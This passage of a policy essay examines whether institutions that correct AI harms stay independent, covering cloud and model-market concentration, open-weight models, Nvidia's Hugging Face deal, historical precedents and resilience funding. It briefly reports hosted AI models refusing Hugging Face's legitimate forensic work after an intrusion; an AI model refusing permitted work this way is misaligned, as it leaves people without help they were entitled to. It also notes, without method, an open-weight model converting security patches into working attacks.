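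The market for cloud computing, in which organisations rent servers instead of buying them, is about as concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. They do compete, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's share rose by three percentage points in a year while Amazon's fell by three. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time, but both also develop frontier models, so their arrival adds no new AI companies.

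Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* discusses the five frontier developers with the most resources: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. These five are less independent as checks on one another than they look, because two of them do not own most of the hardware they run on. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, in early 2026 OpenAI rented most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented most of its from Amazon and Google. Google therefore competes with Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power.

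Most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier models, so smaller developers can rent some of it, though often only from the same companies that build those models.

Governments buy from these companies too, as the Defense Department did when it offered its staff Google's Gemini. If a court used Gemini to summarise the filings in a lawsuit against the department, the judge and the defendant would both be relying on the same company's model. Switching to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic might not make the court much more independent, because the big cloud companies host those models alongside their own, and the new model could run on the same servers.

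Sharing a model can also hide its mistakes. Suppose a model misreads a rule about housing benefit, and a caseworker who uses it refuses a valid claim. The ombudsman's office asks the same model whether the refusal was lawful, and the tenant's legal adviser asks it whether an appeal is worthwhile. All three get the same wrong answer, so neither review is an independent check, and nobody appeals.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

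Open-weight models are probably the best answer to this concentration. A court or newspaper can run one on its own hardware, where no supplier can withdraw it or quietly change it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and recent measurements support that expectation. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index combining many tests.

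The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Whether a lag matters depends on the job. An auditor rechecking a million benefit decisions can manage with a model that is four months old, and probably with one much older, but a newspaper defending against hackers who have the newest model may not. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware, which many organisations would rent from the same cloud companies. Smaller models avoid this problem, and Epoch found in 2025 that those small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

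A more serious weakness is that few companies make strong open-weight models, and many of those companies are Chinese. In spring 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, against 159.4 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8. If the Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, copies already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind every month.

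The US government could also limit who uses open-weight models. By October 2026 it had not banned Chinese ones but was restricting them through procurement bans and other means, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Procurement bans could leave public auditors and inspectors more dependent on the large American suppliers than private citizens are.

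### Checks that have worked so far

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, used one of these models to investigate an intrusion into its own systems after hosted models had refused to do the forensic work (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026; Fortune, 2026). Another American chatbot might not have been as independent an alternative, since companies that fear the same misuse tend to adopt similar safeguards, and it might have refused too. Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open-weight models, but it said the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted ones.

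Competition authorities are also investigating Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The department began a wider investigation of Nvidia under President Biden and has continued it under President Trump. France has its own antitrust investigation.

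The American and French investigations of Nvidia are fairly good evidence for pluralism. The American one survived a change of party in the White House, and the French one doesn't depend on who is the American president. But neither has yet stopped Nvidia from doing anything, and the company expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Stan reports that the Justice Department declined to comment on the inquiry but added that advancing "Super Intelligence", as the White House now calls AI, remained a priority.

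In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. More than 18 million people use the site to share over three million models. If Nvidia keeps the promise, users may notice little difference. But a site people use to avoid depending on a few AI companies would still belong to the company whose chips many of them already depend on.

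The new state laws on frontier AI add regulators whom the president doesn't appoint. But the Justice Department's task force could weaken several of these checks at once, so it may be a shared cause of the kind in the table.

Citizens can use AI as well. In Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss public comments on proposed regulations. Officials can easily ignore a thousand identical letters, and most people don't have time to study a rule and write a specific objection. AI makes specific objections easier to write. By one 2025 estimate, people used AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The software that swamps agencies, causing the congestion that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear, also helps people with real complaints describe them well.

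### Who gains most from an open model

Critics answer that open-weight models also help the people whom these checks are meant to restrain. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it once it is released. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and 29 other companies and industry groups called for open-weight models, warning that a few closed models could become single points of failure. But they also conceded that modified copies of open-weight models are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Many of the signatories would also profit from wider use of these models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to run them.

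Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A secret police force could use that ability against journalists, and few newsrooms have the staff to use it to defend themselves.

Governments have some ways to respond. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

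Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strong for large states. They point out that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a nation state. A ban on open-weight models would leave such governments with their own systems while depriving their citizens of independent ones, and it could entrench whoever grants exemptions from it. The reply is weaker for a provincial governor or the ruling party of a small country, who may not be able to train a strong model but can easily download one.

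How much each side gains from AI also depends on the information it already has. Suppose a police chief and a reporter download the same model. The police chief gains much more because he or she can use it to search arrest files, phone records and camera footage, while the reporter has only public documents and whatever sources hand over. Wide access to models may therefore do little for watchdogs unless they also have access to records, and freedom-of-information laws could matter as much as open weights.

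### Separate actors under the same pressure

Competition can push every actor in the same direction. Schneier and Sanders describe a series of arms races in which each side adopts AI because the other side has. Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases, then faced more cases that people had filed with AI help. Academic journals are using AI to review submissions because AI-generated papers are flooding in. Schneier and Sanders think that any advantage is usually temporary, and that the companies that sell the AI profit whoever is ahead.

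Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about firms and governments that replace people with AI. If five newspapers each lay off reporters because the other four have done so, their decisions are separate but have the same cause. The pressure to adopt AI could therefore act like the one-in-ten event in the table, even though no dictator is giving orders and no single model has failed.

Some of this dependence is easy to avoid. A legislature could bar ombudsmen from using the same model as the agencies they oversee, for example, and courts could keep enough staff to work without AI for a month. Schneier and Sanders also favour antitrust action and public alternatives to corporate AI. A model run by the government would make courts and newspapers less dependent on companies, but a watchdog that used it would become more dependent on the government it is supposed to watch.

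### What foreign institutions cannot do

Other countries add more actors, but they have little power inside a country whose institutions have fallen under one group's control. French competition officials can punish Nvidia for what it does in France, but they can't order another country's government to reopen a newspaper or rerun an election.

China shows that having many actors may do little to limit power. The police forces that Beraja and colleagues studied could choose among several facial-recognition companies, but this didn't protect protesters, because the companies all served the same kind of customer. The dozens of democracies elsewhere also didn't give protesters a court in which to contest how the police used the software.

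Foreign institutions can still help. Newspapers abroad can print what domestic ones can't, universities can employ exiled scholars, and foreign developers can publish models that discuss subjects a government has banned. This preserves knowledge for a country that begins to recover, and it makes it unlikely that every country loses its correcting institutions at once. But it may do little for people who live under captured institutions for thirty years. Federal countries have some protection, because a state or province with its own courts, police and elections is a domestic check that the national government doesn't fully control.

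## The reply that past technologies never ended correction

A captured government can outlast the people who live under it, but defenders of the normal-technology view can point out that no technology has yet ended societies' ability to correct harm everywhere or for good. Steam-powered factories, cars, broadcasting and the internet all did great harm. Each time, courts, legislatures and newspapers survived in many countries and eventually brought some of the harm under control. If societies kept correcting themselves through all four, it seems reasonable to expect the same with AI.

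The Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on a similar assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from past technologies in obvious ways, but think it similar enough that established patterns should hold unless there is specific evidence against them. They apply this mainly to the speed of diffusion. The historical reply extends it to whether correcting institutions survive, which is a bigger claim.

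### Cars, a market crash and social media

Car safety is a good example in favour of the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of motoring people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, and that today's expectations took more than a century to develop. In the United States much of the change came in the 1960s. After the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book about dangerous car designs, General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. Reporters found out, the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing, and in 1966 Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for cars. The US road death rate per mile driven is now less than a quarter of what it was then, though better roads and medicine also helped.

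In this case General Motors attacked a critic who was trying to correct it, and the attack failed. But cars gave the company no special means of silencing critics beyond the money from selling them.

Share prices plunged in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, and in June American regulators approved the first circuit breakers for individual shares. They could move quickly because prices were public and exchanges kept records of their trades.

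Social media fits the reply less well. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulators were slow and that the harm is hard to attribute. Social media may also be the closest precedent, because the algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition from TikTok pushed other companies to put more recommendations in their feeds.

They cite the European Union's Digital Services Act as an example of a precautionary approach. The act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, among other things. But the EU adopted it in 2022, 18 years after Facebook launched.

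This could be slow but working correction, since legislators did eventually act. A critic could reply that if social media makes it harder for people to agree on facts, it also delays agreement about social media. Nobody has shown that this explains the delay, and ordinary difficulties, such as lobbying and the companies' control of their own data, may be enough to explain it.

### Why British wages caught up

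British factories became far more productive during the Industrial Revolution, but for decades most of the gains went to their owners. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a worker's pay could buy) rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

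The pause may have been milder than these figures suggest. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of national income and found that output per worker grew about 1.6 times as much as real pay between 1770 and 1840. Allen's figures imply 3.8 times, measured from 1780. Crafts also found that labour's share of national income barely changed. He thinks pay grew slowly because productivity did, and that economists who want a precedent for AI taking income from workers should look elsewhere.

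But averages hide what happened to particular groups. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes Britain's handloom weavers, who mostly worked at home and competed with the new power looms. There were about 240,000 of them in 1820. A parliamentary committee estimated that a weaver's weekly pay could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. A weaver aged 20 in 1800 would have been about 70 when prosperity became more widely shared.

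The weavers' case also shows that a society can detect a harm without undoing it, though correction capacity requires both. Weavers petitioned Parliament repeatedly, and by 1835 its committee had published their evidence, so Britain's rulers knew what was happening to them. But the rulers had little reason to act. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the government prevented workers from bargaining together over pay. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the crowd by force, an event now known as the Peterloo Massacre.

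### What ended the pause

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attribute the later improvement to a mixture of technology and power. From about 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, whereas power looms had mainly replaced people. Workers also gained the means to claim a share of the profits. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, the Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, and the Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions legal protection. Loungani, reviewing the book for the International Monetary Fund, concludes from its evidence that organising workers is the most important of the dozen or so remedies it proposes.

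Allen credits investment instead. In his model, higher profits gave factory owners more to save, and their savings paid for machines, housing and railways. By the middle of the century the country had enough capital to match its new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. He calls the rise in inequality "self-extinguishing", almost the opposite of self-entrenching. If he is right, unions and voters were not needed to end the pause.

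The timing supports Allen's account of wages, which began to rise steadily in the 1830s or 1840s, when most working men still could not vote. Unions and factory laws probably explain more of the change in working hours, child labour and safety, which wage figures leave out. Allen's model doesn't show that owners would have given up child labour once they had enough machines.

Both explanations assume that employers need workers. In Allen's model, investment eventually raised wages because it was hard to substitute machines for people, so more machines also meant more demand for workers. If AI could do most of the work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, neither unions nor investment would protect workers in the same way.

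In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he changed his mind and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour.

AI has not ended employers' need for workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will move into jobs controlling it. If they are right, the nineteenth century remains a useful guide. Acemoglu and Johnson worry about a weaker version of the same problem, in which employers still need workers but use AI to watch them minute by minute. They think this would shift power towards managers and make workers less likely to share in the gains. They also stress that people choose how to use a technology, and that AI could instead give workers better information for solving problems.

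### Rulers who feared railways

Workers' power matters partly because rulers seldom give up power freely. In his Nobel lecture, published as *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2025), Acemoglu explains why a wealthy elite might extend the vote. During a crisis it can promise to share its wealth, but people know it could break the promise once the crisis passes. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable. Peaceful reform of this kind often depends on the threat of something worse, such as a revolution.

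Similar pressures can lead to different results. By 1900 a few American companies, such as Standard Oil, dominated their industries and were gaining political power. Reformers then won laws against monopolies, a federal income tax and more room for workers to bargain collectively. In Venice, once one of the most innovative cities in Europe, a few rich families took control of politics in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and shut out newcomers. An oligarchy governed the city until Napoleon conquered it in 1797. Acemoglu thinks small differences in a country's existing institutions can decide which path it takes when a large shock arrives, and that AI may be such a shock. If so, a recovery in one country is weak evidence that another will recover.

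Acemoglu also explains why some rulers resisted industrial technology. The Russian and Habsburg empires were wary of railways and factories because they expected unrest to follow. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ruler receives 10 a year under the old system. A new technology would raise this to 12, or reduce it to 4 if the ruler lost power as a result. With a 30% chance of losing power, the ruler can expect an average of 9.6 a year afterwards, so a patient ruler blocks the technology. With a 10% chance, the average is 11.2 and the ruler allows it.

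AI could change this calculation because it can be used both to drive growth and to control the unrest. Nineteenth-century emperors who feared railways accepted slower growth to keep control. A ruler whose police can predict and prevent protests might get the growth without sharing power. The history of industrialisation is therefore a poor guide to how long such a government could last.

But centralised rule also discourages people from trying new things. Acemoglu describes research he did with two colleagues, which found that academics at Chinese universities apparently changed their research topics to please the deans and officials who controlled their funding and promotion. Autocracies may fall behind even with excellent surveillance, and their rulers may then have to accept some reform to catch up.

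### When radio changed hands

Radio is better evidence than railways about the entrenchment objection, because it changes what citizens hear about their government. Maja Adena and four other economists studied its effects in Germany in a 2015 paper. Before 1933 the Weimar Republic broadcast pro-government news, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his government broadcast pro-Nazi programmes, and the effect reversed in the election that March. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. These effects were strongest in places with a history of antisemitism, while the propaganda had the opposite effect in places with little such history.

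Radio helped the Nazis secure power once they had it, but it did not cause their rise. Their share of the vote grew from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while their opponents controlled the airwaves. In 1932, the last governments before Hitler's brought the regional broadcasting companies fully under state control, so he took over a system that officials had built to support an earlier government.

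Some Germans tried to correct this, but the regime ended only when Allied armies defeated it in 1945. By then it had murdered millions of people. Rwanda is a second case. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in 2014 that one radio station's broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the 1994 genocide. A rebel army ended the killing by winning the war.

The two cases limit what the historical reply can show. Radio never ended correction worldwide, but in Germany it helped a government prevent correction from within, and outsiders had to restore it. Radio belonged to national governments or companies, so some countries kept free institutions while others lost them. Some of the free countries then helped defeat Germany, although the Soviet Union, itself a dictatorship, did most of the fighting on land.

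### How often democracies recover

Political scientists have counted how often countries recover from damage to their institutions, whatever caused it. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies cases since 1900 in which autocratization, a sustained decline in a country's democratic institutions, led directly into democratization. The researchers now call these cases U-turns. The latest published results, which run to 2023, are in a brief from the V-Dem Institute, a research group that measures democracy around the world.

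According to the brief, 46% of the declines that began in democracies ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down. Most of these countries regained roughly their earlier level of democracy, and on average the decline began to reverse within five years of its start. Zambia and the Maldives are recent examples. Over the past 30 years, countries restored democracy after 54% of breakdowns, or 42% of all declines that began in democracies. The institute says that U-turns are becoming more common, which fits the figures only if the 46%, like the 54%, is a share of breakdowns and not of all declines.

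The two recent percentages also make it possible to work out what happened to the rest.

| Out of 100 declines that began in democracies, past 30 years | Number |
|---|---|
| Democracy broke down and then returned | 42 |
| Democracy broke down and had not returned | 36 |
| Democracy had not broken down | 22 |

Some of the 36 countries may still recover, especially those where democracy broke down only a few years ago. Even so, the table fits neither the claim that institutions always recover nor the claim that serious damage is usually permanent.

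Recoveries may also be short-lived. By one count, nearly 90% of the countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 failed to keep their regained level of democracy for five years. Even a short period of authoritarian rule can leave behind laws and officials that are difficult to remove. Poland's voters ended the Law and Justice party's eight years in government in 2023, but by then the party had filled the constitutional court with its allies. The courts remained damaged under the new government, which struggled to undo the changes because a president allied with Law and Justice could veto its laws.

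The worldwide evidence is also mixed. Kaufman (2025) cites research that the share of countries that are liberal democracies has fallen from 24% to 19% since 2010, although the share that are democracies of any kind is close to a record high. He accepts that outright collapse is uncommon, but thinks that counting only collapses leaves out a much larger number of countries where democracy has weakened without ending. He also cites research that autocratization has been fairly rare since 1900 but has become more frequent since 1992.

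The five-year average suggests that countries recover mainly when they act early. This would happen if damage makes correction harder, the effect that the parameter c represents in the toy model. But it would also happen if some countries had stronger institutions from the start and therefore recovered both more often and sooner. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare countries with similar institutions that responded at different times. The figures also don't show what part technology played, and almost all the declines began before governments could use the AI systems of the 2020s.

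### AI among markets and bureaucracies

Another version of the historical reply answers the objection that steam engines and cars never acted on institutions. *AI as Social Technology*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all organise people and simplify a complicated world so that large numbers of people can deal with it. A price sums up a great deal about the supply of a product, and a census category reduces a person's life to a label. The essay describes AI models as a new way of producing such summaries, and as part of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that has already lasted two centuries and disrupted society many times.

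On this account, institutions have long experience of technologies that change how they see the world and who holds power. One of the essay's examples is Chicago's grain trade in the nineteenth century. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers did not have to inspect every load. But the owners of grain elevators, the buildings where it was stored, could mix good grain with bad until the mixture just qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated and eventually organised, although it was hard to do so against rules that looked purely technical. Illinois took over grain inspection in 1871, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate the elevators.

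The farmers' objection was close to the complaint that people cannot contest a decision made by software, and the farmers won. But they could vote, and the elevator operators had no influence over how legislators learned what farmers thought.

The essay also argues that AI may not give autocrats the control they want. A government that punishes all open dissent has little data on what dissent looks like, so a model it trains to predict unrest may miss the unrest that matters. Local officials in China already distort economic statistics to impress their superiors, and they could also distort the documents an AI system summarises. The essay concludes that nobody really knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule.

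But citizens are not necessarily safer when their rulers are misinformed. The essay's own example is the famine in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests and few people could safely report that the numbers were false. The central government took grain that the provinces couldn't spare, and more than 30 million people starved. China's leaders did eventually correct course, but only after one of the worst famines in history. If AI gives autocrats distorted information, it could make their mistakes worse without weakening their rule.

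Even so, the essay weakens the claim that AI is unprecedented. Bureaucratic statistics also affected the institutions that notice harm, and societies with elections and a free press adapted to them. Critics need to explain why AI would be harder to adapt to, and their best answer is probably that AI, unlike a census, can also replace the people who do the adapting.

### How much a clean record proves

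Suppose ten earlier technologies were comparable to AI and none of them ended correction. Even if each had a 26% chance of ending correction, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none did. With 30 comparable technologies, the same would be true if each carried a risk of nearly 10%. So the record alone can't exclude a risk that most people would consider intolerable, though it does count against the view that disaster is almost certain.

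The result depends even more on which technologies are counted. A critic would keep the printing press, the telegraph, radio, television and the internet, but leave out steam engines and cars, because nobody thinks they prevented people from noticing or reporting harm. With five cases and no failures, the same test would allow a risk as high as about 45% for each technology. The count of no failures is also debatable, because it excludes radio in Germany and Rwanda on the grounds that other people put an end to what was happening there.

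Defenders can fairly answer that the critic's list is selective too. The same technologies also helped people expose abuses, and many harms would have been harder to correct without the printing press or radio. A full account would have to weigh this benefit against the damage for each technology, and historians do not agree on how to measure either.

People who write freely about past technologies live in societies where correction survived, so their evidence may suffer from survivorship bias. This is a smaller problem for claims about individual countries, because historians in free countries can study unfree ones, and research on autocratization counts the countries that did not recover. The bias is more serious for the claim about the whole world. There has been only one world to observe, and if it had permanently lost correction, nobody could freely report the loss.

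A record of eventual reform also sets a low standard, because any harm that stopped in the end counts as a success. By that standard the handloom weavers' case is a success, although most of them died poor. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a much higher standard for the opposite claim. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they count a loss of human influence as permanent only if people no longer have any realistic way to win it back. They think that handing decisions to AI does not establish permanent loss, since people may keep the power to take those decisions back, and that each step towards such a loss needs its own evidence.

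Many of the harms that worry critics lie between these two standards. If a country spent 40 years under a government it couldn't remove and then recovered, that would not refute the historical reply, but people who were 30 at the start would be 70 by the time the country recovered.

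## The reply that societies can pay in advance for resilience

Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that a society can spend money now on inspectors, researchers, courts and reporters, so that they are strong when the harm arrives, rather than wait 40 years to find out whether its institutions recover.

The toy model supports building resilience early. Suppose new harm has risen to 0.11 a year and harm can disable correction completely (c = 1). While total harm is below 0.5, a correction capacity just above 0.44 is enough to stabilise it. A society that waits until harm reaches 0.7 needs a capacity above 0.52 to reduce it. The capacity needed rises to 0.69 when harm is 0.8 and to 1.22 when harm is 0.9, which is about three times the 0.4 the society started with.

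Paying for defences also avoids the liberal objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raised against licensing in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because it does not take away anyone's freedom to build a model. The people who pay may still object, particularly if the money comes from a tax on their companies.

### What the money would buy

Technical expertise in government is most directly relevant to the harms that critics describe. A welfare office that buys software to assess claims needs someone who can test it first and reject it if it fails. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Societal Resilience Team that monitors how people use frontier AI in different settings and advises the government on risks such as operators relying on wrong answers.

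Reporting systems need money too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, takes its cases from news reports. It may therefore include a chatbot that insults a customer but miss an office that wrongly rejects a few hundred claims. Aviation has a better arrangement. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, pays for the system but leaves NASA to run it.

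Early warning also depends on research into how criminals and hostile governments actually use AI models, which few people have done. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers concentrate on what models could do and know remarkably little about such use.

Whistleblower protection is cheap by comparison, since it mostly requires a good law and an office that enforces it. But it helps only when people witness the wrongdoing, and if a mayor uses software to pick which restaurants to prosecute, there may be few witnesses.

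There is some evidence of what funding local journalism achieves. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in a 2020 paper that American local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a local newspaper closed, apparently because nobody was watching how they spent the money. On $100 million of debt, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year, which would cover much of a reporter's salary.

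Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has harmed journalism and the arts, and that governments should consider taxing AI companies to fund both. They also think many deals between publishers and AI companies have been exploitative, because publishers can't bargain collectively. One remedy they mention is compulsory negotiation supervised by a regulator. This would bring newspapers money without a government grant.

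They recommend stronger safety nets to compensate people who lose from automation and to calm public anxiety. Safety nets may also help correction, because a clerk who would lose health insurance by resigning is less able to refuse an improper order. OpenAI's *new policy ideas for the intelligence age* describes a project by the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, to design "livelihood insurance". It would pay out after broad changes in an occupation, so presumably workers wouldn't have to prove that AI had cost them their jobs.

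### What funders have spent so far

The largest new source of money is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the country's largest charity. It gave away about $41 million that year.

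Little of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is available as cash, according to Dobler (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation*. Its giving has still grown quickly. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Associated Press). By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*).

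That is still only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't a private foundation.

Only part of the billion is for resilience. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, divides the money among disease research, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience, and counts some of it towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

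None of the four areas covers courts, elections or the press. Zaremba chose the four areas because their risks are large and close, and says the programme will expand. The foundation does give some money to journalism through a separate fund, described in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The fund's 163 grantees can spend the money as they like and don't have to use AI.

Britain and the AI industry pay for smaller research programmes. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces grants for work on protecting infrastructure and public services as they adopt AI. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, runs a similar scheme for safety research, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists recent recipients.

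| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zaremba's AI Resilience programme | Over $130 million, in preparation in 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| OpenAI Foundation's community fund | $50 million, October 2026 | 163 nonprofits, in services, the arts and local news |
| AISI grants | Up to £4 million | 20 projects on infrastructure and social systems |
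| Frontier Model Forum grants | Just over $5 million | 11 research projects on AI safety and security |
| US Congress, public broadcasting | $535 million a year, until 2025 | Local television and radio |

The only large sum in the table that went mainly to the media is the one that Congress has stopped paying.

These amounts are tiny compared with spending on AI. Dr. Web, the German site that published Dobler's article, also reported in December 2026 that OpenAI would probably spend $45 billion more that year than it took in. That is about $123 million a day, so the resilience grants Zaremba announced would cover roughly one day of the shortfall. The comparison is a little unfair, since an auditor's salary is much less than the cost of a data centre and a good defence can be cheap. But it gives an idea of how much faster funding is growing for building AI than for coping with it.

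Governments have both built up and cut back public bodies that support resilience. Britain gave the body that became AISI £100 million when it set it up in 2023, while Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and election offices from hackers, lost about a third of its staff during 2025. The White House also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, a major funder of independent research, by more than half for 2026. Because Congress controls the budget, it could refuse, and it cut the foundation by only a few percent.

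### Mending software and protecting a court

Advance preparation worked well in one case from October 2026. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them to PHP's developers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

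Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would break into sites before their owners installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Five days is too short to rule out quieter break-ins.

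The defenders already had researchers looking for flaws, a private channel for reporting them, and site owners who knew how to limit the damage. Companies that rely on PHP had also set up a foundation in 2021 to pay some of PHP's core developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that defenders adopt AI looks sound here too, since AI helped find the flaws.

But the flaws did not let attackers dismiss PHP's developers, cut their pay or forbid them to publish a patch. Everyone with influence over the repair also wanted it to succeed. This is technical resilience, and it suits cyberattacks and epidemics, where the threat comes from outside the organizations that respond to it.

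Political resilience is the ability of courts, electoral commissions and watchdogs to keep working when the people in power want to weaken them. Watchdogs such as American inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside government departments, had budgets, trained staff and legal protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Doubling their budgets the year before would have done little to protect them.

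Lazar and Cuéllar think AI could make this problem worse, because a perfectly obedient, AI-run bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and avoid human checks. Much of what a technical resilience budget pays for, such as secure systems and reliable models, would also make that bureaucracy work better.

The two kinds of resilience overlap. Cybersecurity funding protects election offices from foreign hackers, and a government that wants those offices weak can end it. But a fund for biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety could meet all its goals and still leave a country's courts as exposed as before.

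### Who pays the watchdog

The obvious sources of money for political resilience are governments and AI companies, which the watchdogs are supposed to check.

The OpenAI Foundation is in an awkward position even if everyone there means well. Its equity in OpenAI was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, so a 1% fall in the company's value would cost it $1.4 billion, more than it promised to give away in a year. A newspaper that took its grants and then exposed a serious fault in ChatGPT would make its funder poorer. The foundation might well pay for such reporting anyway, but an editor may hesitate to ask.

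Company money has also reached public bodies. In a $50 million partnership, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation will help cities use frontier AI in public services. The cities may gain a great deal, and officials who learn how AI works may judge it better. But those officials may also become reluctant to criticise the industry that gave them the tools.

Contracts can reduce the problem. When OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children in November 2026, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and the right to publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Those terms protect findings once a team has them, but they don't determine which questions get funded or whether a team with unwelcome results gets a second grant.

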